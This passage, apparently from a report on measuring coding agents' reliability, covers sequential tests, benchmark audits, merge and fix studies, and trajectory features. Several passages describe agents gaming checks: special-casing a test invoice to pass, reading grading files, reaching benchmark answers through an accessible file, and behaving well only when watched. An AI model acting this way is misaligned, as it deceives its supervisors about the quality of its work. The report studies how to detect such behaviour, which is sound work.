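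The method has some limitations. It compares only two rates, and if an agent's true rate is around 8%, Λ has no tendency to rise or fall, so the test may run long and end with either verdict. It also ignores the prior. After 12 clean tasks, the probability that the agent is careless is about 1% for a supervisor who started at 9%, but 8% for one who started at 50%. Finally, an agent that behaves well only when watched passes as often as a reliable one.

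### Which signals are worth recording

The supervisor can often record more than one thing about each task, but storage and reading time cost money. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, worked out when one source of information is better than another for every purpose. Suppose a dashboard shows suspect events but loses half of them at random, so that it shows an event in 1% of a reliable agent's tasks and 10% of a careless agent's. An event on the dashboard still favors carelessness by ten to one, but a clean task favors reliability by only 0.99/0.90 = 1.1. Twenty clean tasks therefore multiply the odds that the agent is reliable by 6.7, compared with 58 if no events were lost.

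The dashboard is a noisy copy of the log, because anyone with the log could produce the same information by discarding events at random. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that this is equivalent to no decision-maker preferring the dashboard, whatever their prior and loss function. Blackwell also showed that n independent readings of the more informative source are more informative than n independent readings of the other.

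Many pairs of signals have no such ranking. Suppose the supervisor could instead record whether the agent skipped the full test suite, and that this happens in 15% of a reliable agent's tasks (perhaps because the suite is slow) and 60% of a careless agent's:

| Signal | Likelihood ratio when it appears | Likelihood ratio when it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Edited a test unasked | 10 to 1 for careless | 1.2 to 1 for reliable |
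| Skipped the full suite | 4 to 1 for careless | 2.1 to 1 for reliable |

A supervisor who wants strong grounds to withdraw an agent after one task would choose the first signal, while one who wants to clear good agents quickly would choose the second. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, showed that with two hypotheses the comparison depends only on false alarms and misses. Here each signal does better on one of these errors, so the choice depends on what the supervisor has to decide.

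In practice the question is usually whether to add a signal to a record that already exists. Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, answered it for contracts. Let a be the agent's hidden action, x the outcome that the principal already sees, and y the extra signal. The signal is uninformative if the joint probability splits as

f(x, y; a) = g(x, y) × h(x, a)

If the likelihood ratio between any two actions depends only on signal x, then signal y adds no information about the agent's action once x is known. Holmstrom's informativeness principle holds that using y as well as x can make both the principal and the agent better off if and only if y does add such information. Even a very noisy signal can help if it adds information and costs nothing to obtain and use.

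Holmstrom gives the example of a machine repairman paid according to how long the machine runs. Some breakdowns come from a part he does not maintain, so recording which part failed allows a better contract. For a coding agent, the equivalent is recording whether a build failed because an outside server was down. A second copy of the same test result would add no information. Holmstrom also notes that cheaper monitoring, such as investigating only after a bad outcome or checking at random, is still informative. His informativeness principle doesn't measure how valuable a signal is, and he refers readers to Blackwell's comparison for that.

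The 1979 proof relies on a simplification called the first-order approach. It assumes that if the agent has nothing to gain from working slightly more or slightly less, it has nothing to gain from any other change. *The Informativeness Principle Without the First-Order Approach* (Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb, 2019) shows that the principle can fail without this assumption. For example, a manager might be tempted to put the firm's money into a pet project. Recording office hours would reveal whether the manager is shirking, but it has no value here because a manager pursuing the pet project also turns up at the office. A targeted audit of the investment is valuable because it can expose both the shirking and the pet project.

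They replace the principle with a stricter condition. The signal has to change the likelihood ratio between the desired action and every alternative, not just the neighbouring ones. A signal that meets this condition can still be worthless if using it to discourage one tempting alternative encourages another equally, but such an exact balance occurs only in a vanishingly small set of cases.

The number of test runs in a session may reveal an agent that is slightly less thorough than it should be, but an agent that special-cases the leap-day invoice in the tests can run them just as often. A second leap-day invoice that the agent can't access would expose the special case. The same problem arises when the supervisor is estimating the agent's type rather than writing a contract, because a signal that separates reliable agents from careless ones may have a likelihood ratio of 1 between reliable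 agents and those that behave well only when watched.

### Estimating a type and giving an incentive

In Holmstrom's model, the principal knows the contract and so already knows which action a rational agent will take, as Holmstrom concedes in a footnote. The principal uses the signal to make that action worth choosing, not to find out what the agent did.

Estimating how hard an agent worked and motivating it to work can require very different records. Demougin and Fluet (1998), in *Mechanism Sufficient Statistic in the Risk-Neutral Agency Problem*, consider an agent who undergoes n identical pass/fail checks. Estimating the agent's effort requires the number of passes. To motivate the agent as cheaply as possible, the principal needs to know only whether the agent passed every check, and pays a bonus if so. An agent who fails one check therefore loses the same bonus as one who fails them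 all. This result assumes that both sides are risk-neutral and that penalties are limited, a setting Demougin and Fluet chose because it makes the contrast as large as possible.

A supervisor who recorded only whether every task was clean would lose most of the evidence about whether an agent is careless or reliable. For example, a careless agent is nearly 4,800 times as likely as a reliable one to have exactly five suspect events in 20 tasks. But it is only 3 times as likely to have at least one, since a reliable agent also does in a third of such runs. Because it is unclear whether a bonus means anything to a coding agent, most supervisors will find the count more useful.

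### When tasks resemble each other

All the calculations so far multiply probabilities from one task to the next, which is valid only if the tasks are independent once the type or failure rate is fixed. Sessions of one model share the same weights and usually the same instructions, which is fine because the supervisor wants to measure the disposition they share. The calculations become unreliable when the tasks also resemble each other, because a single strength or weakness then determines the outcome of many of them. An agent that handles time zones correctly will get through forty time-zone tasks, but the fortieth adds very little evidence of its reliability.

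Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect. If tasks come in groups of size m, and ρ measures how strongly results within a group go together (0 for not at all, 1 for always identical), the effective number of tasks is

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that with groups of 25 and ρ = 0.1, the effective sample size is about 29% of the nominal one. 300 clean tasks then give about as much evidence as 88 independent ones, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 1% to 3.4%. The paper describes substituting the effective sample size for the nominal one as a rough first approximation and recommends modelling the correlation directly.

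Repeating a single task is worse, because however many times the supervisor repeats it, the effective number of independent runs can never exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between runs of the same task. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) measured ρ for models that judged the same answer ten times. Across 21 combinations of model and prompt on one benchmark, ρ was between 0.50 and 0.93, so the ten judgements carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. Coding sessions probably vary more than one-word verdicts, so these figures show the risk but don't estimate its size for agents. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) recommends averaging the runs of each task first and then using those averages as the data.

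The supervisor also has to decide how to count runs that do not finish. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) does not score these runs, which may have exhausted their budget, for example. It leaves them out of the failure rate and reports completion separately. A supervisor who leaves out abandoned sessions without reporting them could give a good rating to an agent that gives up whenever a task is hard.

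Another approach avoids the independence assumption. The supervisor places a hypothetical bet against the claim that, given everything that has happened so far, the chance of a suspect event on the next task is at most 2%. The stake starts at 1, grows tenfold on a suspect event and shrinks to 0.816 of its value on a clean task. If the claim is true, the bet is at best fair, since 0.02 × 10 + 0.98 × 0.816 ≈ 1, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The supervisor can therefore check the stake after every task and stop at any time. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) uses certificates of this kind for systems of several agents and shows that the best-tuned bet reproduces Wald's test exactly, as these multipliers do. But the claim is about each next task, not the average. An agent that averages 2% but fails in bursts violates it, so a large stake may result from bursts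 rather than a high average.

### When the tasks or the agent change

An agent's overall failure rate depends on its mix of tasks. If an agent fails 1% of date-handling tasks and 10% of login tasks, the same agent has an overall failure rate of 1.9% when a tenth of its tasks involve login code and 5.5% when half do. Counting failures separately for each type of task avoids this problem, but leaves fewer tasks in each count. If an agent completes 300 tasks without a failure and only 30 involve login code, we can only put an upper bound of about 10% on its login failure rate.

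*More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) estimates a separate rate for each category of task, but lets the estimate for a category with few tasks draw partly on data from the others. It repeats the calculation with 32 different priors and reports the range of results. A wide range suggests that the estimate for that category still depends largely on the prior. An estimate with a narrow range may still be imprecise, because the range leaves out the uncertainty that comes from a small sample.

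Reliability also depends on the length of the task. If each step has an independent 1% chance of causing the task to fail, a ten-step task fails about 10% of the time and a hundred-step task about 63%. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) argues more generally that a single pass rate isn't enough to judge reliability on longer tasks, and fits a step-by-step model to agents' traces instead.

The agent may also change, and a long good record then makes the change slower to detect. After 200 clean tasks, the odds that the agent is reliable have grown by a factor of more than 10¹⁷. If an update makes the agent careless the next day, simple Bayesian updating needs about 136 more tasks on average to bring the odds back to where they started. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) argues that the question after deployment should be whether the system's behaviour has changed,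 and recommends methods designed to detect a change.

CUSUM, a standard method of this kind, makes a small change to Wald's test. Whenever Λ falls below 1, the supervisor resets it to 1, so the agent can't build up credit from clean tasks. Two suspect events within about ten tasks then raise an alarm, even after 200 clean tasks. However, even a reliable agent will eventually set off a false alarm. A higher threshold makes false alarms rarer but slows the detection of real changes.

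A supervisor who knows that something has changed can adjust the estimate without waiting for an alarm. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that a new model version is a fresh draw from the original probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%. The probability that the agent is careless, which had fallen to 0.2% after 20 clean tasks, then rises to about 1%. When estimating a failure rate, the supervisor can instead count each old task as a fraction of a new one. At a weight of one fifth, 300 clean tasks under the old version count as 60, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 1% to 5%.

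The one in ten and the one fifth are both judgements. The discount should probably be much smaller for a changed prompt template than for a new model, but a harness update can matter as much as a new model. The supervisor can check the discount by running the old and new configurations on the same past tasks. If the results differ on many tasks, the old record should carry little weight, even if both configurations have the same overall pass rate.

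## What commits, tests and merges show

The calculations above assume that someone has already sorted an agent's tasks into clean and suspect ones. A supervisor who sees only finished work has to do the sorting with test results, merges and whatever happens to the code afterwards. Careless work can score well on all of these:

| Measure | What it records | When it arrives | How careless work can score well |
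|---|---|---|---|
| Tests passed | The code gives the expected result on the cases someone wrote down | Minutes | The fault lies in a case nobody wrote down |
| Pull request merged | A person or an automatic rule accepted the change | Minutes to weeks | The task was easy or the review was light |
| Review comments | How much reviewers wrote | Before the merge | The reviewer approved without comment |
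| Later fixes | Someone found a fault and repaired it | Days to years | The fault rarely shows |
| Reverts | Someone undid the change | Days to months | Nobody noticed, or other code already depends on it |
| Code survival | Nobody has edited the lines | Months | Nobody uses the code, or nobody dares to touch it |

### Tests that reject correct work

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, consists of 500 real issues from 12 open-source Python projects. The agent gets the issue's description and the old code, and its solution must pass tests that it can't see. Three experts independently checked each task before the benchmark came out in 2024.

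OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second check of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests were too narrow. For example, one task's tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests covered things the description left out. One task describes a single fault in a mathematics library, but its tests check the fixes for three.

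These 138 tasks were hard for models, so the 59.4% flaw rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But at least 82 of the 500 tasks (16%) are flawed. An agent that solved all the others would score about 84%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%. For an agent scoring near that level, one more failed task is weak evidence that the agent made a mistake.

Some models passed flawed tasks, including GPT-5.2, which solved 31 that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. When a correct solution would normally fail, a pass suggests that the agent has seen the answer or found a way around the tests. A supervisor could plant a few such tasks in a trial and count every pass as suspect.

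OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. AI agents under human supervision identified 200 broken tasks, and engineers identified 249 in a separate review.

### Tests that accept bad work

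The SWE-bench Pro audit also found tests that check too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete fix can pass. The engineers chose this as the main problem in 9.4% of the tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review. The estimate evidently depends on how much the reviewer thinks a test should cover.

An agent can pass a weak test with faulty code by accident or through reward hacking. For example, if a test checks only one leap-day invoice, an agent can write a special case for that invoice and pass every time. In the AgentSpy experiments, all the agents caught reading their grading files ran on the same model, so a supervisor shouldn't assume that all agents reward hack at the same rate.

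A supervisor can measure reward hacking with a hidden test, such as the second leap-day invoice described earlier. If a real repair passes the test 95% of the time and a special case passes it 5%, a pass favours the real repair by 19 to 1. However, the test has to stay hidden, and it covers only a fault the supervisor thought of.

Another check is to ask the people who maintain a project whether they would accept the code. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, recruited four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects. They reviewed 296 AI-written patches without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that the maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests, even after an adjustment for inconsistent reviewing.

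The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years before, and they accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a raw rate of 34% becomes 50%. A supervisor who counts every rejection as a failure would fail about a third of these merged patches.

The reasons for rejection also imply different things about the agent. Some patches were wordy or ignored the project's conventions, which the tests were not meant to check. Others passed the tests even though they broke unrelated code or did not fix the reported problem. METR points out that each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor can usually revise. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the 50% figure may be out of date for current agents.

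### What a merge adds

Most large studies of merges use AIDev, a dataset of agents' work on GitHub. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) covers 932,791 pull requests by five agents (OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code) from 116,211 code repositories (roughly, projects). A smaller set of 33,596 pull requests from popular repositories also includes comments and reviews.

In the most popular repositories, maintainers merged 61% of the agent pull requests they closed (6,774 of 11,048), according to *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026). Bug fixes did worse in a somewhat wider set of repositories. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) leaves out Codex and finds that maintainers rejected 46% of 3,225 fixes by the other four agents. These figures should be compared with merge rates for human work. *Reviewing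 Beyond the Change* (2026) cites such a comparison for the same developers on the same projects, in which maintainers merged pull requests made with Claude Code less often than the developers' own.

The rejection of a pull request may have little to do with its code. The reviewer may have lost interest, or someone else may have fixed the problem first. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) cites a finding that only 35.7% of rejected agent pull requests show a clear failure by the agent.

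A merge is equally hard to interpret without knowing who looked at the change. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) reports that 84% of the 33,596 pull requests in popular repositories had either no recorded review or reviews only by other agents. The paper adds that a maintainer may read a change without leaving a comment. The figure also pools all pull requests, so a few very active projects can dominate it. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) instead calculates a rate for each project and finds that the typical project merges almost nothing without review.

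Projects that do skip reviews seem to choose which ones to skip. In these projects, 69% of agents' test changes were merged without review, compared with 25% of their bug fixes. This looks like sensible triage because a bad test rarely breaks a product, but one of the three ways to make the billing test pass is to change it so that it expects the wrong total. These projects are least likely to review pull requests that only change tests.

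Comments are probably the weakest of these signals. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) finds that pull requests from four of the five agents draw more comments on average than human ones. This could mean worse code, harder tasks or more attentive reviewers. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) follows 224 organisations that develop AI and counts human comments per thousand lines of code. By June 2026, the rate had fallen to 36% of its early-2024 level for pull requests with detectable AI use and to 46% for the rest. Because the rate fell for both groups, most of the decline probably comes from a change in how people review. An agent that draws fewer comments in 2026 than in 2024 therefore hasn't necessarily improved.

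### Fixes after the merge

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues looked for merged changes that someone soon had to repair. For each merged pull request, they searched for a later one in the same repository, within 30 days, that carried a "fix" label and edited at least one of the same files. People and then a language model checked whether the later pull request fixed the earlier change. One of the researchers rechecked a sample and agreed with 90% of the model's positive judgments in it.

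Over the same period, 3.68% of agents' merges needed a verified fix (74 of 2,012), compared with 2.34% of people's (95 of 4,063). Within the same repositories, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' merges (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). The difference is probably real but only 1.3 percentage points. If a careless agent differed from a reliable one by the same amount, it would take about 167 merges without a fix to raise the odds that an agent was the reliable one tenfold.

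Half of the 30-day fixes came within the first week, which gives supervisors quick feedback. It also means that the measure mainly picks up faults that show quickly. If a team merges code in October 2026 that special-cases one leap-day invoice, the fault may not show until the next invoices dated 29 February arrive in 2028, and by then the agent will have had a clean record on this task for more than a year.

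The agent that made the original change also opened 69.6% of the verified fixes to agents' merged pull requests. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues conclude that agents largely finish their own job, but this may only mean that a developer who delegates a change also delegates its repair. These repairs also raise the count of merges, because an agent that submits a faulty change and then repairs it has two merged pull requests, one more than an agent that gets it right the first time.

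### How long the code lasts

Some studies follow each added line until someone changes or deletes it. They usually report a hazard ratio, which compares how likely agents' lines and human lines are to be changed at any moment after the merge. A ratio above 1 means agents' lines are changed sooner.

Studies conflict on whether agents' code lasts as long as human code. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) found no statistically significant difference across 182 repositories (hazard ratio 1.11), but found that agents' code needed more corrective changes (ratio 1.49). Other studies found that human code lasts longer, or that the result depends on the agent. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) suspected that differences in method explained some of the conflict. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, they analysed 854,139 lines from 2,802 merged pull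 requests in 88 ways, each of which they considered defensible.

Code from agents that people supervise, mostly Copilot, tended to last longer than human code whichever method was used. For Devin, which works more independently, the result depended on the method. When the analyses treated every line as independent, 15 of 22 showed that people or agents modified Devin's code sooner than human code. When they allowed for lines in the same repository changing together, only 3 did, no more than after the labels were shuffled at random. Tasks that resemble each other raise the same problem. One clean-up commit can change thousands of lines at once, and those changes are closer to one observation than to thousands.

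It is hard to judge code quality even from a well-measured survival rate. Good code may change quickly because the product is growing, and an unused function may stay untouched for years. The reason for each change is more informative, but Rahman and colleagues found that classifying these reasons with simple keyword rules agreed poorly with human labels. The evidence that people modify Devin's code for different reasons than human-written code comes only from those rules.

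### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per person within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies the company's records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. By April 2026, active developers were opening an average of 44.3 pull requests a month each, 2.09 times the early 2025 average of 21.2. The researchers' more cautious estimate, based on comparing developers within the same month, is a 1.46-fold increase due to AI.

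Reverts fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. The merge rate fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat, but the share of pull requests that failed to merge grew from 9% to 15%.

Review changed much more. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment from 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The merge rate therefore shows little about quality, because the people and programs deciding what to merge had changed. He and colleagues accept this and rely more on what happened after the merge, reasoning that reverts and fixes would rise if lenient review let in more faulty code.

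That is true only if people still notice the faults. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 pull requests are faulty. At first, reviewers catch 50, and the team later reverts 20 of the 50 that get through. Then review weakens and catches only 25. If developers also read less of the code after the merge, they may find and revert only 20 of the 75 faulty changes. The number of reverts is the same, but 55 faults remain in the product instead of 30.

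In the study, pull requests with the company's AI label were about 6 percentage points less likely to be reverts, which are changes that undo earlier ones. This is one of the study's more favourable results, but it doesn't measure how often AI-labelled changes were later undone. It may only show that developers seldom use AI to write reverts.

He and colleagues also checked whether contributors who submitted AI-labelled work had to fix more afterwards. Within seven days, these contributors were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository, but they were busier in general and were 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature. After adjusting for this, the researchers found a difference of 0.3 points, with a p-value of 0.78, which implies a margin of error of about two points either way. The 1.3-point difference that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found would fit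 easily within that margin, so the two results don't contradict each other.

The company's flat rates are reasonable evidence that quality did not suddenly collapse, which is also how He and colleagues interpret them, but poor evidence that it held steady.

### Rewarding one task out of two

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explained why a target like this can do harm even when nobody cheats. Suppose a developer divides working hours between making tests pass (t₁), which the employer can count, and handling cases that no test covers (t₂), which it can't. The developer gets a salary s plus a bonus b for each hour's worth of passing tests, and the cost of effort C depends only on total hours:

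payoff = s + b × t₁ − C(t₁ + t₂)

An extra hour of work is equally hard for the developer on either task, but it earns a bonus of b on the first and nothing on the second. If b is above zero, the developer therefore puts all their effort into the first task.

Suppose a developer is content to work 8 hours a day on two tasks, and tests measure only the first. Without a bonus, the developer has no reason to prefer either task and might as well divide the time equally, as the employer wishes. Neither task is much use without the other, so say the work is worth t₁ × t₂ to the employer, where t₁ and t₂ are the hours spent on each. The equal split is worth 4 × 4 = 16. A bonus for passing tests might make a 10-hour day worthwhile to the developer, with all 10 hours spent on the first task. More tests would then pass, but the work would be worth 10 × 0 = 0 because the second task got no time.

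In a case like this, the employer does best to pay a fixed salary, even though it can measure the first task perfectly. Real tasks usually overlap more than these two, so the damage is usually smaller. The employer can also look for a way to measure the second task or give the two tasks to different people. With coding agents, a supervisor could have one agent write the fix and another write tests that the first never sees.

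The company that He and colleagues studied set a target that counted merged pull requests but not careful reviewing, and careful reviewing then declined, as the theory predicts. However, the number of pull requests more than tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so reviews would probably have become less thorough even without a target. The researchers also found no sign that developers split their work to raise the count, and the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61.

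A coding agent can learn to special-case tests without any motive like a bonus, because training a model to pass tests reinforces whatever passes them. A supervisor can cause the same problem by choosing between agents based on their pass rates. Suppose one configuration repairs faults properly and passes 80% of its tests, while another special-cases the difficult ones and passes 95%. The supervisor will wrongly choose the second.

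### Easier tasks and mixed authorship

Comparing agents by their merge rates is fair only if they get similar work. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) finds that maintainers accept documentation and build changes more often than features and bug fixes. Suppose they merge 92% of a reliable agent's documentation changes and 70% of its features, but only 88% and 60% of a careless agent's. If 80% of the reliable agent's tasks are features and 80% of the careless agent's are documentation, the careless agent has the higher overall merge rate, 82% against 74%, even though its rate is lower for both kinds of work.

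The agents in AIDev receive work in different ways. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) explains that maintainers assign existing issues to Copilot, while Devin can explore the code and select tasks itself. Codex has a high acceptance rate and fast merges, but *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* suggests that people may give it simpler and better-defined tasks. The sample in *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) also covers 13 active weeks of pull requests for Cursor but 32 for Devin. Comparing agents on the same kind of task helps, but a label such as "bug fix" covers both a typo and a fault that takes a week to find.

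It is often unclear whether a person or an agent wrote the code. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from developers who agreed to share their logs, and recorded whether the person or the agent wrote each committed line. The agent wrote nearly all the committed code in 41% of sessions, and both contributed in 34%. In the remaining 25%, the person wrote all of it and used the agent for other tasks, such as explaining code.

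Work attributed to people can also contain agents' code. *Agentic Much?* (2026) acknowledges that its methods miss some agent activity on GitHub. At He and colleagues' company, 36 of the 113 developers who appeared never to use AI had opened at least one pull request with the AI label. These mistakes usually make agents and people look more alike than they are. If a fifth of the "human" merges in Takerngsaksiri and colleagues' study were really agents' work, and needed fixes as often as the other agent merges, the true human fix rate would be about 2.0% instead of 2.34%. Agents' merges would then need fixes 1.8 times as often as people's, instead of 1.6 times.

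People also filter what an agent writes. In SWE-chat, only 59.4% of the code agents produced was committed, and users chose not to keep most of the rest. A careless agent that works with a careful developer can therefore have a good commit record.

Users kept 65.0% of the agent's code in sessions where it wrote nearly all of the code, compared with 55.9% in joint sessions. Baumann and colleagues note that this could reflect better code or less scrutiny. An automated scanner found about 3.2 times as many security weaknesses per committed line in the sessions where the agent wrote nearly all of the code as in joint ones. This gives some reason to suspect less scrutiny, though the projects may also have differed. A supervisor needs the agent's drafts as well as the final code to separate the agent's reliability from the developer's, but Git's history usually contains only what the developer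 decided to keep.

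## What the sequence of tool calls shows

A trajectory includes the agent's drafts, dead ends and test runs, so two sessions that end in the same commit can give a supervisor very different evidence about the agent. But a session may have hundreds of steps, and each harness records them in its own format, so a supervisor has to reduce the logs to something countable before comparing them.

### From a log to a few features

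*What Resolve Rate Hides* (Shu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) describes TraceProbe, a program that uses fixed rules to sort each step of a session into one of nine kinds of action, such as reading a file, writing a file, searching or running a command. It also labels most actions by their outcome, for example whether an edit lasted to the end of the session or the agent later overwrote it. In one pair of sessions that both passed the tests, Claude Code with Opus 4.6 fixed a bug in 10 steps without a failed action, while OpenCode with GLM-5 took 49 steps, many of them spent on errors and recovery.

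Suppose two sessions fix the 29 February invoice with exactly the same patch. We can sort their actions into five kinds (search, read, run, edit and test) and then compute a few features:

| Feature | Session A | Session B |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence | search, read, run, edit, test, test | search, read, read, search, read, edit |
| Order: ran the code before editing it | Yes, and saw the wrong total | No |
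| Repetition: rereads of an unchanged file | 0 | 2 |
| Coverage: share of the test suite run | All of it | None |
| Stopping: last action | A passing run of the full suite | The edit |

The two patches are equally good, so the difference between the sessions matters only for predicting what the agent will do next time. If a reliable agent submits a fix without running any code in 5% of sessions and a careless agent does so in 40%, the likelihood ratio for Session B is 8 to 1 in favour of carelessness. This assumes the agent could run the code. If the project's software wasn't installed in the sandbox, both kinds of agent would have skipped that step and the ratio would be 1.

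Sorting tool calls into categories also loses detail. A command that runs one trivial test gets the same label as one that runs the whole suite, unless someone writes a rule to separate them.

### Which features go with success

CoderForge-Preview is a public collection of 413,278 trajectories from agents working on software issues. One analysis of it excluded the 155,144 trajectories that contained only successes and compared passing with failing sessions in the rest.

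Failing sessions are longer, but mostly because hard tasks take longer. If we pick a passing and a failing session from different tasks in the collection's SWE_Rebench part, the failing one has more shell commands 70% of the time. If both sessions come from the same task, this falls to 53%, barely better than a coin toss. The analysis therefore relied on same-task pairs in which only one session had the feature in question. These are the results for 77,169 trajectories:

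| Feature of the first 30% of the session | How often the session with it was the failing one | As odds |
|---|---|---|
| Edited three or more files | 63.7% | 1.8 to 1 |
| Repeated an identical command | 59.6% | 1.5 to 1 |
| Ran more than five commands that weren't tests | 57.5% | 1.4 to 1 |
| Used less than 40% of its commands for tests | 56.3% | 1.3 to 1 |

These signals are weak. Even if they were independent, it would take about four as strong as the first to shift the odds tenfold. The first three may also partly reflect session length, because a longer session has a longer first 30% and so more chances to repeat a command or touch a third file. The share of commands spent on tests doesn't have this problem, so it is more convincing than you would judge from its odds alone.

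Some habits a reviewer would praise, such as testing between edits, were slightly more common in the failing session, probably because a struggling agent goes through more rounds of editing and testing. Small samples were also misleading. In a first pass over 2,000 trajectories, a long stretch of reasoning at the start identified the failing session 59.5% of the time, but this fell to 51.0% with the larger set. A team with a few hundred sessions is unlikely to find reliable warning signs in its own logs.

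TraceProbe covers 2,500 sessions, in which five combinations of harness and model each attempted all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The clearest warning sign was a search loop, meaning at least ten searches or reads in a row without an edit or test. Search loops occurred in 56.1% of failed sessions and 41.1% of successful ones, a likelihood ratio of about 1.4. Since 73% of all sessions succeeded, a search loop lowers the estimated chance of success only to 66%.

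Part of this difference also comes from task difficulty. Search loops occurred in 34% of sessions on easy tasks and 68% on hard ones, and hard tasks fail more often. If loops depended only on which of the three difficulty levels a task had, Shu and colleagues' counts imply that they would still occur in 49.8% of failed sessions and 43.5% of successful ones. Difficulty therefore accounts for roughly two fifths of the difference, and probably more, since the three levels are coarse.

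The two analyses seem to give conflicting results on testing. In the TraceProbe data, successful sessions were slightly more likely than failed ones to end without a recognised test run (63.2% against 58.2%). But none of the five combinations had a passing test or similar check in more than 4.4% of its sessions. Either the agents could rarely run tests in that set-up or the program failed to recognise the commands, so the result is only weak evidence against testing.

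Shu and colleagues also aligned failed sessions with successful ones on the same task. Where the two worked on different functions, the difference typically appeared about 20 steps before the failed session ended. That would be early enough for a supervisor to step in, but on a new task the supervisor has no successful session to use for comparison.

A feature that holds up in the same-task comparison predicts which sessions will fail, but reliable agents have bad sessions too. To judge how reliable an agent is, a supervisor has to count how often the feature occurs across many of its tasks and compare that rate with the rate for other agents on similar tasks.

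### Repeating the same task

Running an agent several times on one task holds the difficulty fixed. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* does this for 15 agents on two benchmarks, GAIA (questions that require research and tools) and τ-bench (simulated customer service). It uses twelve metrics in four dimensions:

| Dimension | What the metrics cover |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs agree in outcome, mix of actions, order of actions and resources used |
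| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success, by three measures |
| Robustness | Whether accuracy survives technical faults, a changed environment and reworded instructions |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a constraint, and how badly |

The published overall scores match the average of the first three dimensions, so an agent with a poor safety score can apparently still rank well for reliability.

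*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) defines the metrics. For T tasks, where p̂ₜ is the share of runs on task t that succeed, outcome consistency is

C = (1/T) × Σ (2p̂ₜ − 1)²

Suppose an agent attempts three tasks five times each and succeeds five times on the first, four times on the second and never on the third. Its consistency scores on the tasks are 1, 0.36 and 1, for an average of 0.79. The task it always fails raises the average as much as the one it always completes.

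The score also depends on the number of runs. An agent that succeeds half the time at random should score 0, but with five runs per task it would average 0.2, because five results never split evenly. Scores are therefore comparable only if they come from the same number of runs. The tracker's original formula had a worse flaw: it gave 0 to any task whose runs didn't all have the same result. The Princeton team corrected it after four readers pointed it out.

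In a study of 15 agents, accuracy climbed steadily over 24 months of model releases, while overall reliability improved only a little. All 15 were more consistent in their mix of actions than in the order of those actions. Agents could also reach the answers to the GAIA benchmark, in one case through a file in a directory they had access to, which would let them succeed very consistently without solving the tasks. The researchers closed the gaps they found.

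*Consistency as a Testable Property* (Raj, Krishna and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Indian Institute of Management Bangalore, gives the usual measure of order. The distance between two sequences of actions is the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other, divided by the length of the longer one. Sessions A and B both start with a search and a read, but their other four steps all differ, so their distance is 4/6, or 0.67, and their similarity is 0.33.

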